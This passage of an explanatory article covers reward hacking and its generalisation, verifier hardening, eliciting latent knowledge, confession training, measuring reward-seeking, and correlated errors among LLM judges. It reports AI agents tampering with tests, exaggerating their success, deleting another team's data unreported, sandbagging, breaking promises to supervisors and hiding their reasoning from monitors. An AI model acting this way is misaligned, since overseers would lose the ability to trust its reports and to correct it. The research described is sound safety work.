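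The Cursor figure doesn't fit neatly into the categories above. A fix that an agent finds online may be correct, so the verifier's result can be accurate for the code even when people draw the wrong conclusion about the agent's ability. An engineer would be sensible to look for an existing fix first, but rewarding this in training would teach the agent to search for answers, which won't help with a problem that nobody has solved.

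Rates like these depend heavily on the tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found some gaming in every frontier model it tested across eight settings. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models had the lowest, an ordering that would be hard to guess from the Claude figures above.

### Whether hacking spreads

An agent that cheats on a coding test produces bad code, but it would be more worrying if learning to cheat also changed its behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues found a similar effect, which they called *emergent misalignment*, when a model they had trained to write insecure code also began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects.

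In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to hack during the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack drastically increased other bad behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

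Changing the instructions worked better. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that hacking is allowed. The model still hacks and gets the reward, but it no longer breaks a rule by doing so. Training then reinforces "exploit the tests when told you may", which is a narrower lesson than "ignore what people want if that earns reward". Developers also learn where their tests are weak. Rogero notes that nobody understands very well why the method works and that it has known gaps. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it as one of several defences.

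Evans and colleagues had seen a similar effect. When a user explained that the insecure code was for a cybersecurity class, the model could write it without becoming harmful in general.

Anthropic returned to the question in August 2026. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of them flawed or impossible to complete honestly, and called the result "Hacker Opus". It cheated on tests in dozens of ways. It also hacked in a simulation of the July 2026 security test in which OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But on tasks that didn't involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when someone encouraged it to.

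When the researchers told the model that it would receive a grade and made the grader clearly visible, it did some of the things it had otherwise refused to do.

Both studies found that hacking can lead to misbehaviour more serious than bad code. In the November study, this misbehaviour appeared in situations that had little to do with passing a test, such as work on safety research, while in the August study it appeared mainly where the model had reason to expect a grade. A December 2026 report by the news site InternetUA mentions only one finding from the August study, that models which learned to cheat went on to more serious misbehaviour.

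Part of the difference may be only apparent. In the November study, the bad behaviour that survived training with human feedback occurred in complex tasks. A complex task with files, tools and a clear goal looks much more like a graded exercise than a chat does, and the model may have been responding to that resemblance. The studies also used different models and training environments, so the gap may have more than one cause.

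Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model may treat cheating on a grader as acceptable because it serves its training, much as the cybersecurity class made insecure code acceptable. It also reports two other explanations. A writer known as Nostalgebraist separates reflexes, such as an irritating writing style, from plans that take many steps. He expects reflexes to carry over from training to ordinary use, but a plan to break into a website to appear only where breaking in helps. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes automatic graders, which a model can hack, from rubric-based graders, which it can only flatter or mislead. If people resemble rubric-based graders, models would mislead users more subtly rather than attack them. All these explanations came after the results, and an experiment that changed only whether a task appeared to have a grader would test them better.

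Some evidence favours the narrower view. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, gave o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured what the program would reward, and did so more as training progressed. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models to hack in tasks where this did only minor harm. Successful hacking in tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28 to 78 percent. So hacks can become much more harmful even if models only hack in graded tasks. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, which would have made it easier for the behaviour to spread between them.

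Other evidence suggests that hacking also happens in ordinary use. Transluce, a research organisation, examined records of people using coding agents and looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, and nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. Although these users weren't grading the agents, most software projects include automatic tests, and an agent that sees them may behave as it did in training. An agent that cheats only on tasks that look graded could therefore still cheat on real projects.

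### A comparison from December 2026

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the tracker's test for reward hacking. Agents work through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. An agent fails if it tampers with the scorer, crosses a boundary it should respect, or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

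OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both had rates of 4.1 percent. Models from these two companies had the seven lowest rates. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent, followed by xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9 percent.

Twenty-five scenarios are too few to separate the leading models. A model that never hacked in 25 independent scenarios could still plausibly have a true hack rate as high as 11 percent. Repeating each scenario five times shows how consistent a model is in that scenario, but is little evidence of how it behaves in situations the test leaves out. The gap between 4 and 60 percent is much too large to be due to chance. But it doesn't show that Google's models in general hack more, because Flash is a line of smaller, faster models, not the company's flagship.

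A low rate on this test doesn't mean a model is safe in other ways. In the tracker's test of hidden malicious instructions, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3 percent of the time.

Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models the tracker ranks. Nvidia's open models were among the worst for reward hacking, so there is no obvious favouritism. Most published figures on model safety come from the developers themselves, which alone makes an outside test useful.

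### Watching the agent

Many reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, and some say outright that they are about to cheat. Rogero quotes examples that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, in which models in training discussed how to make a check succeed without doing the work. A second model can read this reasoning and flag such passages, which gives developers information that the tests don't provide.

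When developers use the flags as a penalty in training, a model can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the hack. Rogero reports that models trained this way can learn to hide their reasoning while they continue to hack. The agent in REALab that learned to move its blocks a little at a time evaded its tampering detector in a similar way. A monitor that alerts people without affecting the reward doesn't directly create this incentive, but someone then has to repair the faulty tests it finds.

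### Moving the verifier out of reach

Many test environments are easy to exploit because the agent works in the same place as the verifier and may be able to change the test files or the software that runs them. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, checked 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks by telling three frontier models to look for ways to pass without doing the work. They found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22 percent. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a popular benchmark, 47 of 89 tasks had exploits. A language model decided which passes were hacks, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand.

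Their first repair is to give the verifier a separate workspace:

1. A program runs a known correct solution and records which files it creates or changes.
2. These files become the list of expected outputs.
3. The agent does its work in its own workspace.
4. The program copies only the listed outputs into a fresh workspace, where the verifier checks them.

If the agent damages the tests in its own workspace, the damaged copies stay behind. But if the list of outputs includes a whole folder, the agent can slip an altered test in with its work.

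Running the tests separately from the model guards against tampering, but it doesn't stop wrong answers from passing. In the train puzzles, the model's only output was its answer, and the list of trains would still pass in a separate workspace.

Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which one model attacks the verifier and another repairs it. The attacker can read the verifier's code, to compensate for being weaker than the models it stands in for. When it finds an exploit, the fixer proposes a change to the verifier, the workspace or the list of outputs. The change must pass a review, and the verifier must still accept every known honest solution. The task must also remain solvable for a model that has seen none of the attack or repair work. After each accepted change the attacker tries again, for up to 15 rounds.

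They tested the result on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with GPT-5.6-Luna doing the attacks and repairs. Stronger models then tried to cheat. For Claude Opus 5, the share of successful attempts was:

| What the attacker knew | Original tasks | After separation | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Published exploits for such tasks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

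These figures measure how well the tasks resist cheating, not how often Opus 5 cheats in normal use, because it was told to cheat. Separation defeated most of the published exploits but did little to stop an attacker that could read the code. The repairs helped even against that attacker, mostly in the first few rounds. After two rounds, the rate had already fallen to 76.8 percent.

The repairs did little harm to honest work. Working honestly, Opus 5 solved 93.1 percent of the original tasks and 91.2 percent of the repaired ones. Checking each change was essential to this result. Without the checks, the verifiers became slightly harder to fool, but honest solutions passed only 71.2 percent of the time. An unchecked fixer can reduce false positives by rejecting almost everything, which increases false negatives.

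Repeated attacks also found weaknesses that a single repair missed. In one software task, the first change stopped agents from submitting their own tests. Later attackers interfered with a tool that the real tests used, then prepared answers for the specific test cases, and then found ways to end the tests early. Each attack appeared only after the fixer had blocked the previous one. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 attacks at the start and made a single repair against all of them, with the same checks on changes. Attackers who could read the code still succeeded 83.3 percent of the time.

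How much protection remains depends on the kind of task. On 53 tasks that asked for faster graphics-chip programs, Opus 5 cheated successfully 81.1 percent of the time when it could read the verifier's code, but no longer succeeded at all when it couldn't. On 155 automatically generated tasks, it still cheated successfully in 35.1 percent of attempts when it was given only the task. Developers who generate training tasks in bulk will therefore probably need more protection than this.

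Zeng and colleagues haven't yet tested whether agents trained on the repaired tasks hack less. The average success rate may not predict this well, because the remaining weaknesses are concentrated in a minority of tasks. Opus 5 beat 17.6 percent of the 102 Terminal Bench tasks at least once in three attempts without seeing the code, and about two thirds of its attempts on those tasks succeeded. A learner that discovered such an exploit would be rewarded for it repeatedly, even if the other tasks were sound. Dropping these tasks from training may be safer than continuing to repair them.

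## A reporter that says what the evaluator would believe

Tests and human raters can grade only what they can observe. The model they grade may contain other information, such as the fact that it altered a test file. If developers could train the model to report this information accurately, they would have a second source of evidence when their own checks fail.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. Their main example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI controls the building's equipment and watches the diamond through a camera. A neural network called the *predictor* takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. A planning algorithm then looks for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

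A thief could take the diamond and keep the video looking good by putting a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the diamond on its pedestal. To predict the video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the screen, and perhaps the empty pedestal behind it, in its *activations*, the numbers inside the network. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes such facts as things the predictor "knows" that are not visible on camera but would change how people judge the outcome. They are called *latent* because people can't observe them directly.

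To extract this information, developers train a *reporter*, here a network that takes the predictor's activations and a question, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and returns an answer.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Training the reporter requires questions with known answers. People watch a video, decide whether the diamond is there, and label the case "yes" or "no". Training then adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels.

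Two very different reporters can do this perfectly. A *direct translator* finds where the activations represent the diamond and puts that into words. A *human simulator* uses the activations to work out what the video shows, and then what a person would conclude from watching it. Their answers to the question about the pedestal are:

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
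|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it, but the camera catches the screen going up | A screen with a film of the diamond | No | No |
| A thief takes it after the screen goes up between two frames | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can correctly label every case except the hidden theft. If they leave the hidden theft out, both reporters get a perfect score. If they include it and label it "yes", as the video suggests, the human simulator matches four labels and the direct translator only three, so training favours the human simulator.

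More labels of the same kind don't help. People can reliably label a case only when they can work out the truth from what they see, and in those cases the truth and their beliefs are the same. A better camera would let them label some thefts that used to fool them, but the two reporters would still differ on any theft that still fooled people.

The raters in earlier experiments approved of wrong answers because they had too little information or time. Here the correct information is already in the network, and the reporter may still give the answer a misinformed person would give.

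### What correct labels can guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove some of this formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the system considers most probable. A system that gives the diamond a 70 percent chance of being on the pedestal is honest if it says the diamond is there, even if the diamond is gone. They show that if a system is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding correct answers might therefore seem a good way to train honesty.

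It fails if the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern. Suppose hidden thefts make up 2 percent of the training cases, and the evaluator labels all of them "yes". An honest reporter that detects the thefts matches 98 percent of the labels, while one that predicts the evaluator's labels matches all of them. Friedl and colleagues prove that in that case, any system that earns the maximum reward in every situation must be an *evaluation simulator*, their more general term for the human simulator.

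Suppose every training label is correct, but the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside the training data. The honest reporter and the evaluation simulator both match every label, so a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable system over another may produce either. The paper's example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. All the labels are right, but the model may later see code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Training has not determined whether the model will then report the flaw or give the engineer's likely verdict.

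The result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It shows only that training can't guarantee honesty if it treats all equally capable systems alike. It doesn't estimate how likely an evaluation simulator is, and it leaves room for methods that examine a network's activations or favour one kind of reporter over another. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, whereas a real predictor might have nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond".

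### Proposals and counterexamples

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training methods that would produce the direct translator. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, most of it in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal could win if it survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far, and ARC then described a new way it might fail.

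These counterexamples are imagined cases in which training still produces a bad reporter. Many of them rely on the assumption that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's activations, so they don't show that a method would usually fail.

A human simulator gives the same answers whenever two videos look the same, while a direct translator can distinguish a safe diamond from a hidden theft. One group of proposals therefore rewarded reporters whose answers were more sensitive to the predictor's activations. But a bad reporter could use the activations as random numbers to pick any story that fits the video, so its answers would vary without revealing whether the diamond was there.

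A more popular idea was to reward answers that are useful to another AI. For example, a second network could read a few of the reporter's answers and try to guess the predictor's activations. The reporter would get more reward when the guess was closer. An accurate description of the screen should improve the guess much more than a random story would.

A reporter's answer can carry information in its wording as well as its meaning. The reporter could choose between "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "on the pedestal is the diamond" to encode one bit of information about the activations. Ten such choices could distinguish 1,024 possibilities, even if every sentence was false. Developers could prevent this by allowing only "yes" or "no" and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another.

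In ARC's next counterexample, the reporter's answers are themselves the code. A reporter could give arbitrary answers about things the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers can avoid questions unrelated to the vault, but they can't avoid asking whether someone tampered with the camera. If a theft is well hidden, the video doesn't settle that question either, so the answer could become part of the code. ARC acknowledges that this requires another pessimistic assumption, that the reporter can compute such a code efficiently, so it awarded prizes to proposals that failed only in this way.

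Sam Marks won another prize for proposing that a reporter's answers should change gradually. Suppose the screen takes one second to go up in the first of a series of thefts, and half as long in each theft after that. In the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and fits between two frames for the first time. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so a direct translator would describe them in almost the same way, but a human simulator would switch from "no" to "yes". Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's activations barely change.

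This assumes that similar activations represent similar situations. If the predictor stored its description as sentences, adding the word "not" would change the activations only slightly but describe a very different situation. A direct translator would then have to change its answer abruptly, and the penalty would count against it.

Training on increasingly careful human judgements can also fail. Suppose developers collect labels from people who have had an hour, a day or a week to investigate each case. The reporter might learn to report what people would conclude after a month. Its answers would be more accurate, but still wrong about any theft that a month's investigation would miss.

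### From a thought experiment to real models

In *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues made a related problem testable. *Measurement tampering* means interfering with measurements so that they show a good result that did not happen. In the vault, if the camera shows a diamond but a scale under the pedestal reads zero, people know to investigate. Detection is hard when someone has tampered with both so that they agree, because a detector then can't rely on a mismatch and has to find some other difference between a real success and a faked one.

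Friedl and colleagues mention this benchmark as a template for testing future solutions. They also cite work by Mallen and colleagues (2024) on language models with hidden knowledge, which researchers can use to test whether a method extracts that knowledge. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to explain a network's activations. Such a model resembles ARC's reporter and raises the same doubt about whether its explanations describe the activations or only match what a person would expect to hear.

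### A separate reward for honesty

In December 2025 OpenAI announced a method that trains a model to report its own failures. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls it an early proof of concept. After answering a request, the model writes a second output, the *confession*, which lists what a good answer should have done, whether the answer did it, and any uncertainties or conflicts.

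A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A coding model that cheated to pass its tests therefore keeps that reward and can earn another by reporting the cheating. If confessing took away the first reward, training would teach the model not to report the cheating.

A model could still learn to fool the judge of its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is nevertheless "the path of least resistance". Their example is a hard programming task where an honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing and a hack has 50 percent, so training favours the hack. If a false denial in the confession also convinces the judge half the time, training favours an honest admission as long as it convinces the judge more often than that. This should be easy, because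 the model can point to exactly what it did.

They tested this with a deliberately weak judge that graded both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the rules, while its accuracy on confessions rose to nearly 100 percent. Counting the words in one sentence identified in the confession is easier than finding the error in a whole letter.

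Barak and colleagues also tested a newer version of the training on tasks unlike the training data. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to report a failed objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure. The trained model seemed to do worse in one test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, where the instructions said that a model scoring above 50 percent would not be deployed. It often admitted giving wrong answers, but not doing so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues don't explain how this training differed from the version in their original paper, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

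Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor given the confession did worse than one given this reasoning, though in some cases the confession helped. Some of these tests were an imperfect match for confessions, because they measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, not whether the model had done something wrong. Confessions also work for models that write no reasoning, but they cover only what developers think to ask about.

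The argument for confessions may not hold in the vault example. An admission about the number of words in a sentence is easy to verify because anyone can count them. In the vault, if the reporter says that a screen is blocking the camera, someone may be able to go and look. If nobody can, the judge has to choose between an unsupported claim that the diamond is gone and a video that shows it on its pedestal. A confident "yes" might then convince the judge more often than the truth, and the human simulator would get the reward for "honesty".

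A confession also can't include a mistake that the model hasn't detected. Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they misbehaved intentionally.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Just as it is hard to tell a direct translator from a human simulator, it is hard to tell a model that does what its developers want from one that does what its grader rewards. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026), describes a way to separate them. The paper uses *reward-seeking* for a model's tendency to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

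In one example, a user asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data indicating that a grader would reward even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training answered "4".

A prompt like this is not a reliable test, because a model may recognise the trick and respond to what it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what the model believes before the test begins:

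1. They generate thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. They generate a matching set with the two preferences reversed.
3. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

The model is reward-seeking to the extent that a copy's behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the copies have no example to imitate. The setup includes a second party because a model told only about the grader's preference might infer that its users or developers want the same thing, as happened in the researchers' early experiments.

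They applied the method to versions of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. It then broke this promise in the following share of attempts, with about 300 attempts behind each figure:

| Version of o3 | Copy that believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Copy that believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
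|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The last row compares two copies of the same version, so it does not show a rise in lying from 9 to 87 percent. Before it saw any of the documents, that version already broke its promise at a rate close to 87 percent. Documents about a grader that rewards finished work left the rate about unchanged, while documents about a grader that rewards honesty cut it to 9 percent. The later version's honesty therefore depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. A second task, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

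The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, o3 followed the grader's supposed preference more as training went on. Its response to conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and leadership, changed much less. The rise was clear in two of the four main evaluations but smaller and less certain in the other two.

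To check that the method measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version had not learned its preference very well, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

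They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained to hack its rewards. For one choice of coding style, the average difference in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) is a shorter account by the same researchers on OpenAI's blog. It discusses the broken promises but leaves out how often the model broke them before the fine-tuning, the figure that corrects the misreading above. It reports that all three versions of gpt-oss-120b came out as expected on short tasks, but not the unexpected result for the version trained to please users. It also leaves out most of the limitations in the full paper. The o3 results come from one training run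 and mostly short tasks, and the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. A small difference in a new model could therefore mean either that it isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't change its beliefs.

The same approach could in principle test a reporter, even when nobody knows whether the diamond is there. Developers could convince one copy of the reporter that the evaluators trust the camera, and another that the evaluators know about the screen. The two copies' answers should match if the reporter is a direct translator and differ if it is a human simulator.

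### Which reporter is easier to learn

When two reporters fit the labels equally well, training may produce the one that is easier to learn. There is a good argument that the direct translator is easier, because the predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond and the translator only has to read the result. A human simulator has to reconstruct a person's view of the video and then reproduce that person's reasoning. ARC accepts that direct translation may be the simplest way to answer if the predictor is simple enough.

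The argument is weaker for a complex predictor. Its activations may represent the world in terms that have no simple relation to "diamond" or "pedestal", so a translator would have to be complicated too. A model of what people believe doesn't have to become more complicated as the predictor improves, so at some point it may be easier to learn than the translator.

One of the prize-winning proposals tried to avoid this by improving the predictor in small steps and updating the reporter each time. For example, suppose that adding a human simulator to a reporter takes 100 units of complexity, while updating the translator after each small improvement to the predictor takes 20. Updating the translator is the simpler change at every step, even after the updates total more than 100 units.

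ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of representing the world. ARC illustrates this with the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. One predictor might track every cell, while another tracks "gliders", patterns that move across the grid. If translating the new representation took 150 units all at once and adding a human simulator took only 100, the reporter would be honest about some situations and not others, depending on which representation the predictor had used.

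Real models may already contain much of what a simulator needs. Højmark and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. They also describe a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This required predicting what an evaluator would believe.

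This makes it risky to rely on honesty being simpler, although OpenAI's confessions became more accurate even with a weak judge. In those experiments, the judge could check an admission once the model had made it. The o3 results suggest that training can strengthen a tendency to follow the grader, but they concern a model's actions, not a reporter's answers about the model's activations. Neither result shows which reporter training would produce for questions that nobody can check.

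If training favours the human simulator, comparing several reporters may not reveal it. Some entrants suggested training many reporters from different starting points and keeping those that agree. ARC replied that this can help only if some of the reporters are direct translators. Even then, human simulators could outnumber them, and selecting for agreement would favour the simulators.

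## A panel of evaluators in which the majority may be wrong

Keeping only the reporters that agree with one another fails when most of them share a mistake. Panels of human raters and AI judges can fail in the same way. A developer who can't check every answer may collect five opinions on each one and follow the majority, or give more weight to the evaluators who seem most reliable. Either way, the developer has to decide whom to trust without knowing the right answers.

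### Trust from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for this that is still standard. Their model gives each annotator a *confusion matrix*, a table with the chance of each reported label for each true label. For example, an annotator might call 10 percent of bad answers good and 30 percent of good answers bad. The algorithm estimates these tables and the true labels together:

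1. It guesses the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. It estimates each annotator's error rates by comparing their reports with those guesses.
3. It guesses the labels again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

For a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely, an annotator who is right with probability p should get a weight of ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). An annotator who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41. One 90 percent annotator therefore outweighs five 60 percent annotators who all disagree with her.

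The model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. But if three out of five always give the same wrong answer, the majority vote in step 1 is always wrong. Step 2 then rates those three as always right and the two honest annotators as always wrong, so step 3 reverses the honest annotators' answers and counts them as further support for the mistake.

Voting is impossible if only one person sees each item. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *Some people aren't worth listening to*, consider a company whose software sorts documents into categories, with a single employee correcting each label. They give each employee a trust score:

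trust = times the classifier agreed with the employee's label ÷ labels the employee has provided.

The classifier then learns only from employees whose score is high enough. This filtering improved accuracy in tests, including some where most of the five simulated employees chose labels at random. But random errors are spread across the categories. With four categories and four of the five employees guessing, 40 percent of the labels are still correct, and each wrong category gets only 20 percent. The classifier had also started with a batch of correctly labelled documents. If the four had shared one false belief, the classifier might have learned it in the early rounds, when it accepted everyone's feedback, and then given the honest employee the lowest score.

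A consistent liar is useful to anyone who knows that he is lying. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this in a method that learns a reward from several experts' comparisons. It extends the Bradley–Terry model with a trust value α for each expert:

P(expert prefers A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−α(r(A) − r(B))).

A positive α means the expert's choices follow the learned reward r, and an α near zero means they are close to random. A negative α means the expert tends to prefer the option with the lower reward, so training uses those choices in reverse.

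The formula contains only the product of α and the difference in rewards. Changing the sign of every reward and every α leaves that product unchanged, so the comparisons fit equally well whether three experts are honest and one lies, or the three lie and the one is honest.

Hosseini and colleagues use the starting point of training to choose between these accounts. They begin with every reward at zero and every expert equally trusted, so the first training step is roughly a majority vote. In simulations, the method learned the right reward in all 200 runs with three honest experts and one liar, and the reverse in all 200 runs with one honest expert and three liars. With ten experts, it succeeded about 99 percent of the time when honest experts outnumbered liars, and did little better than chance when the numbers were equal. Experts who answered at random mostly didn't affect which reward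 it learned.

Starting from a large random reward gave the right result in 62.5 percent of runs with three liars, but in only 36 percent of runs with three honest experts. Such a start ignores the majority, which helps only when the majority is wrong. A single comparison with a known answer could show which account is right, because the two accounts disagree about every pair.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

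A majority can also be wrong when every member of the panel is honest and fairly accurate. Suppose five reporters are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8 percent.

If five reporters are each wrong 20 percent of the time and always err on the same questions, the majority is also wrong 20 percent of the time, so it is no more accurate than a single reporter. The majority is less accurate than a single reporter if exactly three of the five are wrong on a third of the questions, all five are right on the rest, and the errors are spread evenly among them. Each reporter is then still wrong 20 percent of the time, but the majority is wrong 33 percent of the time.

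For an intermediate case, suppose the five reporters give identical reports on 40 percent of questions and independent ones on the rest. The correlation between any two reporters' errors is then 0.4, and the majority is wrong 11.5 percent of the time. Expanding the panel to 15 lowers this to 8.3 percent, but no panel of any size can bring it below 8 percent.

Language models do share errors to about this extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Grading with one model's answers instead of the correct ones inflated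 the scores of weaker models, because any mistake they shared with that model counted as correct.

A common way to summarise this for a panel is its number of *effective votes*. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise. It approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows, and the same kind of limit applies to ensembles of reward models.

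Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked a panel of nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The panel agreed with the reference answers 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94 percent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

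Later measurements covered other tasks and newer models. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges pick the better of two answers.

| Source | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
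| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three frontier models in the last row come from competing companies and were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using a different kind of judge may not avoid the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and two "decision models" from other vendors.

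Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer keys. Suppose three judges each err independently 5 percent of the time, but 3 percent of the reference answers are wrong. Judges who answer those items correctly are marked wrong together, producing an apparent correlation of about 0.33. This affects accurate judges most, because they make few errors of their own. Answer-key mistakes are unlikely to explain all of the correlation, but they make the figure for the frontier models less certain.

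A low number of effective votes also doesn't mean that a panel is bad. In *SynthAVE*, the 21 combinations together did better than any one of them. Adding judges with more independent opinions can lower accuracy if those judges are much worse than the rest. Hossain and colleagues raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five weak models to six frontier ones. The majority of this mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the majority of the three models in the last row of the table.

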